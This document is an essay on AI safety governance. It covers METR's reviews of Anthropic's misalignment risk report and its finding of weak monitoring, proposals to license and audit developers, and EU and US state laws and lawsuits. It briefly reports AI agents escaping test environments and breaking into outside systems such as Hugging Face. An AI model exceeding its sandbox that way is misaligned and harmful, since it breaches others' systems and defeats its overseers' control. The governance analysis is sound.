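METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn with different degrees of access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several dangers, including the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that this risk was low as of July. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

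METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

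That result is more useful than a pass or a fail. If the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if the company's safeguards stay the same. The review came out more than three months after the mid-July date that Anthropic's report covered. Epoch AI's rate is one record-setting model every seven and a half weeks, so nearly two more could have appeared in that time.

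The METR reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test whether the argument held together but not whether the data behind it were right. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

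METR had much better access for a second pair of studies, both published on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it contradicted Anthropic, as an auditor should be willing to do, by saying it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

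The public had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view.

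These reviews can also get a company to correct its work. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, as part of a pilot with Anthropic described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

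The company still decides what happens after a bad finding. Under the Accord, a judgement that a model may have crossed a threshold would go to a committee of the company's own board, which must make sure the company deals with it. None of the four layers requires the company to delay the model, publish the finding or tell a regulator. Anthropic also sets the threshold, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its safety framework.

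### Turning auditors into a profession

If auditors are to hold AI companies to their promises, someone has to hold the auditors to account too. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines whether AI assurance, which means measuring and reporting how far people can trust an AI system, could become a profession with its own training, certificates and code of conduct. For the study, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write technical standards or train others to do so.

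The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each, how to apply it and who should issue certificates. Some thought technical standards would give auditors a clear and consistent task, while others had found that standards narrowed what they could examine. Some also worried that certification might not improve the work. Fifteen interviews are too few to measure how common each opinion is.

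Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certification into modules, so that someone who audits social media does not need the same qualification as someone who audits a bank. They expect the profession to arise mainly from regulation and customer demand. This fits what happened in software engineering, where the licensing exam failed because nobody needed the licence.

Their definitions also clarify some imprecise wording in the Accord. A second-party assessor has a contract with the company it assesses, while a third-party assessor does not. An auditor hired by an AI company is therefore a second party, even though people often call both kinds independent.

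A more detailed plan comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it offers | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with more reliance on what the company provides | Recommended now for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
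| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No auditor can yet guarantee that a determined company has not deceived it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. The yearly certificate that financial audits usually produce would therefore be a poor fit.

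To keep auditors honest, they recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from the industry. A non-profit modelled on the American audit oversight board would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit from more auditing. But they also propose supervision of their own field, which financial auditors resisted before Enron's collapse.

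### A licence to build AI

Auditors are outsiders who often come in after the important decisions have been made. Chinmayi Sharma, writing in the Washington University Law Review, would start with the engineers by requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Candidates would train to a common standard and prove their competence. Licensed engineers would then write binding technical and ethical rules for each area of use, and their own tribunals would investigate complaints and could end an engineer's career.

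Sharma's case rests partly on the hundreds of AI tools that developers built within months, some in four weeks, to diagnose Covid-19 patients or predict the spread of the disease. Studies later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although some hospitals were already using them. In a licensed profession such errors would count as malpractice, and she expects engineers would hesitate to sell such a tool.

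She argues that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate the details of AI design, and that litigation comes too late. Engineers have the knowledge, and many would like to build safer products than their employers ask for. A licence would let them tell their employers that they would lose the right to practise if they rushed a release.

### Malpractice without a licence

Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has explored the smaller step of letting courts treat software developers who are sued as professionals. According to Sharma, Choi considers this for traditional software but doubts that it suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to create a profession, since its institutions would force engineers to agree on standards.

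The choice matters because malpractice law can be easier on defendants than ordinary negligence law. A malpractice court usually defers to the profession's own custom, while a court in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole industry has been careless. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings on the radio. Few tug owners supplied working radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, observing that an entire calling "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

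Suppose every frontier developer tests for dangerous capabilities in the week before release, and a court hears evidence that a month of testing would have caught a fatal fault that one of them missed. That developer could lose under ordinary negligence, but under a professional standard it could defend itself by showing that everyone else also tested for a week. Professional status would then protect the custom that needed to change, so Choi's caution about extending it to AI seems wise.

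### Employers, teams and borders

Licensing works best when one person controls the work and can take their clients with them if they leave. AI engineers can do neither. If an engineer is reluctant to approve a model's release, the company can reassign them and ask a colleague to approve it instead. Many engineers also own shares in their employer, which rise in value if the launch goes well. A licence would change this only if the law required a licensed engineer to sign off on each release, as it generally does for bridge designs, and protected engineers who refused.

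Even then it is unclear whose signature to require. Hundreds of people choose a model's training data, design its tests and decide what to leave out, and the combination of their decisions can make a model dangerous. Under the engineers' rule of responsible charge, the head of the project would answer for everyone's work, but that person may understand less about a given risk than a junior specialist. AI systems also now do some of the research, and METR tried to measure how much they speed it up in its November assessment. A tribunal can't discipline an AI system by suspending its licence, so the responsible engineer would have to answer for the system's work too.

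Licensing is also hard to enforce across borders. A surgeon needs permission to practise where the patient is, but a developer can train a model in one country and offer it worldwide. If California licensed engineers, companies could move their training teams to another state. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in their market, wherever it was built. People could still download models that foreign developers had released for free.

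Licensing therefore looks more promising for the hospital tools in Sharma's example than for frontier models. A small team builds such a tool for a known use, its common errors are familiar, and a hospital could refuse to buy anything that a licensed engineer hasn't approved. At a frontier company, executives decide whether to release a model, and they would not need an engineering licence. The engineers would also probably come from a handful of employers, which could fill the licensing board with their own staff and set requirements that new competitors would struggle to meet. Sharma acknowledges the danger of anticompetitive rules and suggests ways to limit it.

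### Europe's code and the law behind it

The European Union has gone furthest in backing a voluntary code with law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. A code of practice published in July 2025 provides it, including a requirement that companies send regulators a safety framework.

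Companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the code. A company that signs and follows the code has an accepted way of showing that it obeys the law. One that refuses, as Meta did when the code came out, has to show it by other means. This gives companies a reason to sign that doesn't depend on goodwill, which the White House and Seoul commitments never did.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed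 that their agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

The Act may not cover those incidents. It exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies here. If they are right, Europe's powers will be weakest during internal testing, when a company knows least about what its model can do.

The Act also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can now get more from a model by giving it more computing power when it is in use. A model trained with a hundredth of the calculations might match a larger one by making many attempts at each problem, and the threshold would miss it. Regulators also need insiders to tell them what a company has left out. Existing protections for whistleblowers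 are limited, so *AI Act Documents* recommends a dedicated channel for them.

### What California and New York make binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes AI companies' own safety frameworks enforceable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees who report dangers.

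These rules address some of the worst weaknesses of a private pledge. A company can still raise a threshold after its model has crossed it, but it must do so publicly and explain why. However, the state does not require an outside audit or judge whether the threshold was sensible, so a company can make its commitments easy to keep by promising little.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Several of its categories require a death or injury, so an incident with minor direct effects, like OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, would probably not count.

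New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A hypothetical company with $30 billion in annual revenue would lose $100 million by delaying a launch until it had met its own framework. As with a lawyer deciding whether to check a brief, the delay would be expected to save money if the chance of the penalty is greater than the cost of delay divided by the penalty.

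| Law | Maximum penalty | Delay pays if the chance of the penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Never |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | Never |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 11% |

One launch might involve several violations, and a company could lose customers and staff over a public case. But on these figures, the state laws work mostly by exposing broken promises. Only the European fine is large enough to change a company's financial calculation by itself, and only if the Commission is willing to impose something near the maximum.

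### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit could address conduct that these statutes don't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

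If the case goes to trial, the state could obtain internal messages and test results that an invited evaluator might never see. A court might also have to decide what precautions a careful developer takes before running thousands of agents in a hacking exercise. That ruling would not depend on what OpenAI had promised, which makes it valuable in an industry where companies set their own thresholds.

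Courts are slow, though, and the parties may settle before any ruling. A settlement could still be useful if it gave the state a right to inspect OpenAI's tests or required audits with a penalty for failing them. But it would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep their current practices until someone sued them too.

### Will Congress override the states?

Federal law could pre-empt, or override, the state rules. In December 2025, Trump signed the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. The White House (2026) then proposed a legislative framework, which Congress had not enacted by July.

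AI companies have their own ideas about what should replace the state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in late October. The draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some respects and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

A national rule would avoid the state-by-state delays that held up the lawyers' technology clause. It would also be more practical, since companies can't easily build a different model for each state. But its value depends on what Congress replaces the state laws with. If Congress removed California's duty to follow a published framework and added no equivalent, companies could go back to amending their frameworks without giving a reason.

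### When rivals agree to slow down

The most ambitious promise AI companies could make is to hold back together, but competition law complicates it. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and private parties who sue over such an agreement and win can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete for work on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because a profession may not decide for itself that competition is harmful.

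On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement. Similar speeches alone will not meet that standard, because executives may each favour a slowdown for their own reasons.

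Eleven days later the same four companies signed the Accord, in which they agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The White House's involvement does not make those meetings lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had fixed prices with the tacit approval of federal officials. The risk depends heavily on what the companies discuss, and the ratings below are judgements:

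| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share details of a security flaw or an incident | Low |
| Use the same tests for dangerous capabilities | Fairly low |
| Require the same safeguards before any release | Moderate |
| Pause training or releases together | High |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said safety work does not need to wait for one. The case for a waiver is that a company may be able to pause only if its competitors do too. Lawyers may also advise against even harmless conversations because the possible damages are so large.

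The argument against an exemption is that it could hide ordinary collusion. Four companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily start discussing prices too, or set safety requirements that only they can meet. Customers would pay more, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies had delayed a release out of caution or for profit. Most respondents to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a US Chamber of Commerce survey of competition experts, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

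Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share incidents and tests. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break competition law. A joint pause would need more than guidance. If Congress allowed one, it could limit the permission to named dangers, require a government official to attend and approve each decision, and make the permission expire after a few months. Congress could also order every developer to meet the same safety threshold before a release. Companies that only obeyed such a law would not need an exemption, because they would not have agreed on anything with one another.
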